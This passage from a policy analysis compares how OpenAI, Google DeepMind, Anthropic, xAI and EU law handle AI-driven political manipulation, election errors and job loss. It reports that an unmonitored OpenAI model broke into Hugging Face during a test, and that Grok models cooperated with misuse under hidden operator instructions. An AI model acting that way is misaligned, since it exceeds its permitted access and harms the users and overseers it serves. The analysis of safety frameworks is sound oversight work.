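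Rules and monitoring also work only where OpenAI runs the model. In August 2025 it released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI can't monitor what a campaign does with a downloaded copy, so it can test such models and add safeguards only before release.

### A category without tiers

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document alongside the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote it to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The new framework covers political manipulation again, as part of harmful manipulation, which OpenAI defines as the "strategic distortion of human behavior". The definition includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns that manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes.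 OpenAI probably brought political manipulation back because the Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation.

OpenAI treats it differently from the three other categories in the document.

| Category | Risk tiers | Does OpenAI estimate how likely and how severe the harm is? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Yes |
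| Loss of control over a model | Three, partly exploratory | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Not yet |

The tiers for cyber offence describe what a model can do. At tier 1 it offers roughly what an attacker could find in public sources, or some technical help with known methods. At tier 2 it removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. At tier 3 it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

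OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" because the field is so new. That isn't a convincing reason to leave out tiers. The company published four levels of persuasion in 2023, and it wrote tiers for loss of control even though it describes most of them as exploratory. It could have done the same for manipulation and revised the tiers as the evidence improved.

When OpenAI decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable for release, it reviews the tiers for each category and adds a margin of safety. If it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it. OpenAI can't apply this process to manipulation, which has no tiers or thresholds. It could still decide that a model was too manipulative to release, but outsiders would have no published standard for judging that decision.

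OpenAI's main argument is that monitoring after release suits these risks better than testing before it. This is largely right for influence operations. A single article by an invented reporter may look harmless, and the deception becomes visible only when someone connects the accounts behind dozens of such articles. But a risk tier could describe an operation instead of a model. Voters and officials currently can't know what OpenAI would do if it found, for instance, a network that had reached a million voters in the month before an election. OpenAI could say in advance whether it would restrict political use by new accounts, warn the election authorities or publish its findings within a day.

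This document sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI presents these figures as examples, so the definition could cover other kinds of harm, but it includes no measure for lost votes or a distorted election.

### What users may not do

OpenAI's usage policies deal more directly with participation, barring anyone who uses its services from political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and demobilisation. A consultant who wanted a robocall like the fake Biden message would break the rules by asking ChatGPT to write the script, even if nobody heard the recording. The ban on campaigning also covers honest uses, so a town council candidate can't rely on the help a business gets with its advertising.

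OpenAI has enforced these rules in some cases. In January 2024 it suspended the start-up Delphi, which had built a chatbot imitating the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group that supported him. The bot told people it was an AI, so OpenAI was enforcing its ban on campaigning, not just its rules against deception. In May 2024 the company reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and that its services did not appear to have helped them reach many more people. OpenAI published its October 2026 report on the Iranian operation with invented journalists about 15 months after the operators began placing articles, which suggests that detection can be slow.

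These cases show that OpenAI looks for misuse and sometimes finds it, but they don't show what share of misuse it finds. If it reported five operations one year and twenty the next, the increase could come from more operations or better detection. An independent team could test the monitoring by running a harmless mock campaign through ordinary accounts and measuring how long OpenAI's investigators took to notice it. OpenAI's leadership would agree to the test in advance, but the investigators would not be told.

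Chatbots almost never refused the persuasion task in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so the models themselves do little to prevent political campaigning. The researchers weren't running a campaign, but a request from a real campaign would often look the same. OpenAI's ban on campaigning therefore depends mostly on the company identifying the customers who violate it.

### What the models may not do

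In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promised not to allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". This is one of its "red-line principles", which apply wherever OpenAI deploys a model, including in other companies' products. Of all OpenAI's commitments, this one comes closest to covering the full range of harms to participation, because it could apply to false voting instructions or a flood of forged comments as well as to persuasion.

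OpenAI's wording is also vague, because the company doesn't define what it means to erode participation or describe a way to measure it. It is unclear whether honest comments written with ChatGPT would count as eroding participation if they overwhelmed an agency.

The Spec's narrower rule on political manipulation is mainly about targeting. A model may write a general argument for a policy but must not tailor one to exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The rule addresses the fear of targeted messaging that followed Cambridge Analytica, but personalisation added little persuasive effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. A campaign could follow this rule and still use much of what made the chatbots in those experiments effective.

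Models don't always follow the Spec either. The audit *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against written standards for their behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied 79 percent of the time on average but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting a range of political opinions, so the weakness wasn't simply political bias. GPT-4.1 is now old, and newer models may do better.

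On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including human agency, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and reported that the red-line principles had not changed. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text. OpenAI gave the same warning with the previous version.

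### The rewrite of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because much of it dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the rewrite to two events: OpenAI had found that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and during a test another of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

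OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by mid-November. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the April 2025 framework when it declared Astra the company's first model at the critical level for cybersecurity. That designation required stronger safeguards, which no finding about persuasion could have done, because the framework contains no threshold for persuasion. Both reported causes of the rewrite concern hacking, so there is little reason to expect the new version to cover persuasion again, though OpenAI hasn't ruled it out.

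The Hugging Face breach is relevant to OpenAI's case for relying on monitoring. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke in because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. It could also underestimate how persuasive a model is. OpenAI says it still studies how persuasive its models are, but if it doesn't measure each new model before release, it has to guess how closely to monitor the people who use that model for politics.

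## Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers' frameworks

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, set a capability threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. It uses experiments with paid participants to test new models against that threshold. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has no such threshold and deals with elections and jobs outside its main safety policy. xAI, which makes Grok, lists manipulation as a risk but measures it with a word game between two AI models.

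### What DeepMind's threshold covers

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the new manipulation threshold as one of DeepMind's "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. To reach this threshold, a model must be able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

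The threshold requires that beliefs and behaviour change through people's interactions with the model, so of the five harms to participation it covers mainly persuasion. It fits a campaign chatbot that argues with voters, and perhaps the AI personas in a swarm, since they reply to real users. It doesn't fit a recorded robocall or an invented scene in an advertisement, because the audience never talks to the model. Forged comments to an agency don't fit well either.

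Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists "democratic degradation" among the harms that manipulation might cause, along with economic, physical and psychological harms. But the company concentrated on the areas where its own experts thought severe harm was most likely, and the report doesn't specify whether these included elections.

DeepMind kept the definition when it revised the document in April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, still calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. The main addition was a set of lower "tracked" levels, meant to catch harm that is significant but not severe. DeepMind set these for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for manipulation. For example, a chatbot campaign that could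 flip a close governor's race but not a national election may well do significant but not severe harm, in which case DeepMind has no level for it. DeepMind has said that it may add tracked levels for other risks later.

### How DeepMind measures manipulation

DeepMind tests how often a model tries to manipulate people (its propensity) and how well it succeeds (its efficacy). It bases its judgement about the threshold mainly on efficacy.

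The efficacy test for Gemini 3 Pro had 610 participants, recruited in the UK through Prolific. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that DeepMind had instructed to persuade them of a set position and given manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. All participants rated their opinion before and afterwards. The researchers measured behaviour by asking whether participants would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

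DeepMind reports the result as an odds ratio, the odds that someone changes after talking to the chatbot divided by the odds after reading the flashcards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) gives 3.6 as the highest odds ratio for a change in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. This doesn't mean that 3.6 times as many people changed their minds. If 20 percent of flashcard readers had changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47 percent of chatbot users did. If 60 percent of flashcard readers had, it would mean about 84 percent of chatbot users did. The 3.6 is also the largest of several noisy results, so it is probably partly luck.

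Both models stayed below DeepMind's alert threshold, a warning level meant to be triggered before a model reaches the critical level. DeepMind doesn't give the alert threshold as a number in either document, so outsiders can't tell whether 3.6 is close to it. The February card has one sentence on manipulation results and refers readers to the earlier report for details. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz complained that Google had run its safety tests but published only a quick summary.

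Testing on people is a strength, and DeepMind's design resembles the independent experiments on persuasion. The comparison is demanding because the control group also reads arguments, on flashcards. But the efficacy test counts every change of mind, whatever caused it. King (*Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people facts that help them choose in their own interest, from manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses. A participant who changed her mind because the chatbot told her something true and relevant would still raise the efficacy score. Since facts and evidence made Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots more persuasive, a high score could come largely from rational persuasion.

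The propensity test comes closer to King's distinction because it counts manipulative techniques in transcripts. Some transcripts come from the human study, and in others a second chatbot plays a user making a decision. Gemini 3 Pro used these techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when simply asked to help. DeepMind found no sign that using them more often made the model more effective. But for a voter who asks an ordinary question, the unprompted use of these techniques matters more than the efficacy score, and no published threshold applies to it.

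King's announcement summarises the research behind these tests, nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. In some studies, the AI tried to influence how people made simulated investments, and in others, which dietary supplements they chose. It was least effective on health. Success in one area didn't predict success in another, so a reassuring result on investments is little evidence about elections. The underlying paper, by Canfer Akbulut and colleagues, also covered public policy, which is closer to elections, but someone's view of a policy is still very different from a vote. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. DeepMind plans to study deeply held personal beliefs next, as well as audio, images and video.

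DeepMind also had outside testers send Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects including extremism and democratic harms. They found few overtly harmful answers. This is useful evidence about openly malicious requests, but a propagandist can ask for a persuasive article without saying what it is for.

Another outside test, by the research organisation FAR.AI, was less favourable. It measures whether models will try to persuade someone of something harmful. In August 2025, the most cautious model tested still tried in about a quarter of cases where the topic was unambiguously harmful. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, which tested newer models, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried, while Gemini had got worse. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has a manipulation threshold, while OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had improved, do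 not. The test measured willingness rather than effect, and its topics were more extreme than normal politics. Still, a capability threshold does little to shape how a model behaves while the model remains below it.

### What happens if a model crosses the line

If a Gemini model reached the critical level for manipulation, DeepMind would first develop safeguards, such as further post-training, monitoring, account moderation and identity checks on users. It would then test whether people could get around these safeguards. Staff would write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body would have to approve the safety case before any external release. DeepMind also aims to tell governments if a model has crossed a threshold and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety.

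DeepMind's framework differs from OpenAI's 2023 plan, which would have barred the release of a model that still scored high on persuasion with its safeguards on. DeepMind could release an equally persuasive model if it was satisfied that the safeguards would prevent misuse. That is more sensible for a capability with so many honest uses, but outsiders can check less because the decision depends on what the company considers acceptable.

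DeepMind may consider, among other factors, whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less risk. This reasoning is sound for any single release. But Chen and colleagues found that models from several companies were more persuasive than a campaign advertisement, so every company could justify releasing its model by citing the others.

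DeepMind recommends fairly modest protection against theft for a highly manipulative model, the same level as for one that greatly assists cyberattacks. It argues that manipulation does its damage more slowly and that society can defend itself. This is reasonable when voters have months to hear from the other side, but less so on the last weekend before a vote. Stealing a large model may also matter less for manipulation, because Hackenburg and colleagues got a model small enough to run on a laptop to be about as persuasive as a much larger one.

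### What Anthropic's main policy leaves out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. It covers catastrophic risks, which Anthropic describes as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The policy has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What the AI could do | Connection with citizens' influence |
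|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training | None |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Help expert teams cause far worse harm than COVID-19 | None |
| High-stakes sabotage | Make a later global catastrophe much more likely | Could later apply to AI used inside governments |
| Automated research | Replace or greatly speed up large, top-tier research teams | Mentions the "global balance of power" |

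Anthropic's list doesn't include persuasion or elections. The phrase about destabilising global systems might cover a model that could swing national elections, but Anthropic has set no threshold for such a model.

Anthropic's framework partly covers concentration of power. Its fourth threshold is about research so fast that it upsets the global balance of power, which concerns countries and armed groups more than citizens and their own government. But Anthropic also recommends that companies with AI this capable make it hard for any employee, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around the rules on its use. This would guard against an executive using a powerful model for a political takeover. However, it is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone.

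Anthropic's framework also omits job loss, even though its fourth threshold describes AI doing the work of large teams of people, which is exactly what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. Anthropic treats this capability only as a security danger. For now it tests the capability only in AI research, and a model meets the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. AI could therefore replace millions of office workers without coming near the threshold.

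Version 3.0 also weakened Anthropic's commitments. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, traces that pledge to the original version. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. It will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if delay is needed to match competitors that all have strong safety measures. Adding persuasion to the policy would therefore achieve less than it would have in 2025, because crossing a threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to stop.

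Anthropic has revised the policy three times since. Anthropic (2026) lists the changes up to version 3.3, in May, which concern the definition of automated research, outside review and the threshold for novel weapons. None extends the policy to manipulation or jobs. Anthropic could still examine either without rewriting the policy, because the four threats in it are only the minimum. Every three to six months, the company has to publish a risk report that explains how it chose which threats to assess.

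### Where Anthropic deals with elections, power and jobs

Anthropic acknowledges that catastrophic risks aren't the only ones that matter, and points to its usage policy and societal impacts research for the others.

Anthropic's usage policy is its closest equivalent to OpenAI's election rules. Until September 2025, it banned all campaign and lobbying material. It now bans uses that deceive voters, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters, so a candidate for town council can ask Claude for help with an honest leaflet. This serves participation better than a blanket ban but is harder to enforce, because Anthropic has to tell honest campaigns from deceptive ones.

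Anthropic covers concentration of power much more directly in Claude's constitution, which it published in January 2026 to describe the character and values it wants the model to have. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse, as a conscientious official would, to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. The reasoning is close to the argument about soldiers and civil servants in *Gradual Disempowerment*. If training reliably instilled this refusal, it would preserve some of the check on power that is lost when automation replaces these people. But the check would then depend on a company's training methods, and a government could use a different model.

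For elections, Anthropic has tested whether Claude treats political opponents alike. The testers make paired requests, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and compare how willingly and how well Claude answers each. This is a good test for one-sided help, but it can't detect a wrong registration deadline like the one Claude gave for Michigan, because a model could give Democrats and Republicans the same wrong date.

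On jobs, Anthropic has published its Economic Index since February 2025. The index uses records of Claude conversations to estimate which occupations' tasks people bring to the model, and whether they hand those tasks over or work on them with Claude. Few other organisations could collect such data, which would help with the kind of tracking that Kulveit and colleagues propose. However, the index covers only one company's product, and Anthropic is not obliged to act on any of its findings.

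Anthropic also puts its legal obligations in separate documents. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires developers to assess harmful manipulation, so its obligations under European law cover a risk that its own policy leaves out. OpenAI made a similar split when it wrote its Frontier Governance Framework. DeepMind includes manipulation in the same framework as its other severe risks, which makes it easier to see how the company ranks manipulation against them.

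### xAI's word game

In August 2025, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) sorted the main risks into malicious use and loss of control. By the following April, its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) had a section on harmful manipulation, where xAI warns that models with superhuman powers of manipulation could run large disinformation campaigns or "erode societal epistemology", meaning a society's ability to work out what is true.

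xAI's test is much narrower than the danger the company describes. In MakeMeSay, a game developed by OpenAI, one model has 15 turns to get another to say a secret codeword. The first model may not say the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of its games against Grok 3 Mini, a smaller xAI model, down from 13 percent for Grok 4. xAI concluded that a model that does so badly at such a simple game is unlikely to pose significant risks through advanced persuasion.

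Evidence from human participants contradicts that conclusion. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Grok 4 persuaded people more effectively than a campaign advertisement did, despite its poor score in the game. The game tests whether a model can trick a machine into saying a word, which is a different skill from arguing openly for a minimum wage, and voters mostly encounter open argument. Grok 4.20's lower score could also reflect more reluctance to deceive, since xAI found it more honest than Grok 4.

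The card also reports how often xAI's models cooperated with misuse when the operator's hidden instructions encouraged it, which may matter more to voters. Grok 4 cooperated in 16 percent of cases and Grok 4.20 in 32 percent. xAI attributes the increase to the newer model being better at following such instructions. These tests weren't specifically about politics, but a campaign that builds a chatbot on Grok writes those instructions, so a dishonest campaign may be able to misuse the newer model more easily.

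### The remaining developers

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in early 2025 that left out political manipulation. All three covered cyberattacks and weapons. Microsoft also covered AI that acts on its own, and Amazon also covered automated AI research. NVIDIA, which mainly makes AI chips, did list persuasion and manipulation as a hazard and mentioned the erosion of democratic values, but it set no level of persuasiveness at which it would act. None of the four companies treated job losses as a risk to manage.

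The table separates what the three developers with more detailed records on this subject have done about manipulation.

| Developer | Names the harm | Measures it | Sets a threshold | Commits to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes, on people | Yes, exploratory | Safeguards, a safety case and internal review before release |
| Anthropic | Not in its main policy | Political even-handedness, outside the policy | No | Enforces its usage policy |
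| xAI | Yes | Only with a word game | None in its Grok 4.20 card | Nothing specific to manipulation in the card |

### How much the frameworks promise

A company's framework can name a harm while committing the company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses what twelve companies' frameworks commit them to, scoring each on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies.

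Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Nuclear power has had decades to develop its methods, so low scores against that standard aren't surprising. Comparing companies with existing practice in the AI industry is more informative. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

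These scores date from December 2025, before version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework and version 3.1 of DeepMind's, so they don't apply to the current documents. They also measure written promises, which a company may break or exceed. Most of the criteria concern how well a company manages the risks it has chosen, so Anthropic came first without a threshold for persuasion, and the scores don't show how well a company protects democracy.

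Two of the weaknesses are directly relevant to manipulation. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it will accept, and many rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. DeepMind's manipulation threshold uses "substantially", "high stakes" and "severe", so two experts could reasonably disagree about whether a model with an odds ratio of 3.6 had crossed it. Most companies also scored close to zero for looking for risks that nobody has identified yet, such as the harm from the thousand honest letters about a bus route.

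Under the standard Stelling and colleagues apply, a company may leave out a known risk but should explain why. OpenAI only partly explained why it dropped persuasion. Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. That is a good reason for a short policy, but it doesn't explain why election manipulation isn't one of those priorities.

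## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

OpenAI removed persuasion from its own safety framework, but a developer can't remove a risk from a law. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some kinds of manipulation, regulates AI built to influence votes and requires labels on some AI-generated content. Most leading developers have signed a Code of Practice that commits them to assess whether their models could manipulate large populations. A separate law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), covers harm to elections even if nobody intended it. None of these rules deals directly with job losses, and enforcement since August 2026 has concentrated on other risks.

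### What makes a risk systemic

The AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through products that other companies build on them. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

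The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. Their statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

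A developer could argue that political persuasion doesn't meet this definition. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small model as persuasive as a much larger one, so the risk may not be specific to the most advanced models. Companies that have signed the Code can't use this argument to skip the assessment, because the Code already treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

### Bans, election systems and labels

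The AI Act's rules took effect in stages. In July 2026 the EU postponed some of them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current dates.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain manipulative techniques | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
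| Labelling of chatbots, deepfakes and other AI content | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on the output of systems already on sale by then | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including those for elections and employment | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |

The AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal or purposefully deceptive techniques, or exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability, to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. In *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025), the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organisations that support democracy, argues that the ban will rarely help in elections because a regulator would have to show significant harm and a direct causal link to the AI system.

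Significant harm is harder to show than causation, because a voter whom a chatbot tricks into switching candidates hasn't obviously suffered any. Causation may be easier to show than EPD suggests, since the ban also covers harm that is only reasonably likely. A regulator could use a randomised experiment to show that a chatbot tends to mislead people, without finding a particular voter who changed her mind.

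The high-risk category covers AI systems that their makers intend for "influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or people's voting behaviour (Springlex, 2024). It excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans canvassers' routes. Companies that sell high-risk systems will have to manage the systems' risks, document how they work, provide for human oversight and enter them in an EU database.

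Whether a system belongs in this category depends on its intended purpose. Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, regulators would judge that purpose from the company's instructions, advertising and technical documents, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). A chatbot advertised to parties as a way to win over undecided voters would clearly count. ChatGPT probably wouldn't, even if a party used it that way, because OpenAI doesn't sell it for campaigning and forbids that use. If a consultant turned a general model into a tool for persuading voters, the consultant would take on the duties. EPD's concern that intent is hard to prove is most serious for general tools that can make deepfakes as easily as harmless videos.

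The labelling rules cover a wider range of systems. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and synthetic audio, images, video and text must carry a machine-readable mark. People who publish deepfakes, or certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest, must label them.

These rules would have done little against the fake Biden robocall. The voice-cloning company would have had to mark the recording, but someone who answers the phone can't detect a digital mark. Kramer would have had to disclose that the voice was artificial, which would have ruined the trick, so he would probably have ignored the rule. Labelling should work better for ordinary campaign advertisements, because parties have reputations to protect and platforms can check for the mark. The honest letters about the bus route wouldn't need a label, because the duty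 to label published AI text doesn't cover personal, non-professional use of AI.

### What the Code requires on manipulation

The Act sets out model developers' duties only in general terms. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to fulfil them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, includes democracy among the things the Code should protect. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act.

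Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, companies look for systemic risks among five broad types listed in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must also draw on the appendix's examples, which include risks to democratic processes, freedom of expression and economic security, and risks from false content and concentration of power. Each company then works out which of these risks are systemic for its model.

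Appendix 1.4 of the Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It adds that manipulative capabilities "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights".

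This definition is wider than Google DeepMind's threshold, which covers only people who interact with the model. It could include fake news articles and swarms of AI personas. It could also include thousands of forged emails to a regulator's board, if the board's members count as high-stakes decision-makers.

For harmful manipulation, a signatory must do the following:

1. Write scenarios for how the harm could happen, such as a foreign agency running AI personas before an election.
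2. Gather evidence and test the model with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. A rating such as "moderate" is enough.
4. Define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.
5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin of safety. If it isn't, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess it again.
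6. Send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, normally by the time it releases the model. The report must include at least five random samples from each relevant test.
7. Monitor the model after release, give independent testers free access to it and report serious incidents.

A company must define tiers for the four listed risks, including manipulation, but for a risk it identifies itself, it may use another standard if tiers don't suit that risk. OpenAI's published compliance document has no tiers for manipulation, so it appears to fall short of the Code, unless the unredacted version that OpenAI must give the AI Office contains them. xAI's word game between two models would also be hard to defend as a state-of-the-art test when other companies and researchers run experiments on people.

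Outsiders will see little of this work, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce a risk. For example, voters may never learn DeepMind's alert threshold for manipulation, even though the AI Office can find it out.

The deadlines for reporting incidents are also poorly suited to elections. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Elections aren't listed, and the closest category, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, has a 15-day deadline. If a company discovered ten days before a vote that someone was using its model to keep people from the polls, it could wait until five days after the vote to make its first report.

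### Who signed

In April 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter has no practical effect on most of the smaller signatories, because they don't make models with systemic risk. It matters more for Microsoft and Amazon, whose own frameworks of early 2025 left out political manipulation.

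Meta refused to sign the Code, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek wasn't on the list of signatories. The AI Act still binds any company that offers such models in the EU, so a company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it assesses and reduces systemic risks. EPD therefore overstates the case when it argues that companies can opt out "without consequence". But companies that haven't signed don't have to follow the Code's list of four risks, so Meta could try to persuade the AI Office that manipulation isn't a systemic risk of its models, which OpenAI and Google can no longer do.

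### A wrong deadline with no intent to deceive

Suppose a Spanish woman living in Lyon wants to vote there in the 2029 European Parliament election. She asks a chatbot for the registration deadline, and it gives a date a week too late. She relies on that date and loses her vote in France, although nobody tried to mislead her. Audits have found such errors in a noticeable share of chatbots' answers to questions about voting in the US.

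| Rule | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act's ban on manipulation | No | The chatbot made a mistake and used no manipulative technique |
| AI Act's high-risk election category | No | The developer didn't intend the chatbot to influence votes |
| AI Act's labelling rules | Only in part | The chatbot must disclose that it is AI, but the rules don't require correct answers |
| Code's harmful manipulation category | No | The distortion wasn't strategic |
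| Code's wider search for systemic risks | Possibly | Its examples include false content and democratic processes |
| DSA's duty to assess risks to elections | Yes, for the largest services | The duty doesn't depend on intent |

Whether the Code covers voting errors, such as a model giving the wrong deadline, depends on how a company reads it. The Code lists a model's tendency to "hallucinate", or state false things as if they were true, among the possible sources of systemic risk. It also treats a large number of users as a reason for concern. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and less capable models tend to share the weakness that produces a wrong deadline. A developer could therefore reasonably argue for leaving voting errors out of its assessment, even though a single error repeated to thousands of people could prevent many of them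 from voting.

The answer could be different if a political party had built the chatbot to get its supporters to register and vote, even though the woman in Lyon would have lost her vote in the same way. The party would arguably intend the chatbot to influence voting behaviour, which would make it high-risk and subject to the Act's accuracy requirements.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services such as social networks, shops and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce the risks they create, including negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". They must also pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data.

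On 31 August 2026 the Commission placed ChatGPT in this group as a very large online search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It was the first chatbot to receive the designation, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026), OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, and breaches can cost a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue.

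The DSA's strictest rules may not cover everything ChatGPT tells people. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" because it only sometimes searches the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. They see a case for including ordinary chat, because companies must also assess "related systems", but leave the question open.

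The question matters for voters because chatbots tend to give worse answers when they don't look anything up, as de la Fuente and colleagues found. If the duty covered only answers based on a web search, OpenAI could leave the less reliable answers out of its assessment.

Coverage also depends on which product a voter uses. Google's AI search summaries appear in Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023. When the Commission designated ChatGPT, it had not designated any other chatbot, so a smaller rival could give the same wrong date without having to assess the risk.

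A proper assessment of ChatGPT could provide evidence that the American audits couldn't. OpenAI could test ChatGPT's answers about every member state's election rules in all 24 official EU languages, which would be worthwhile given how much worse the models did in Spanish than in English. Outside researchers could request data on how often people ask ChatGPT about election rules. The tests and data wouldn't show how many people lost their vote because of an error, but they would narrow the range of plausible estimates.

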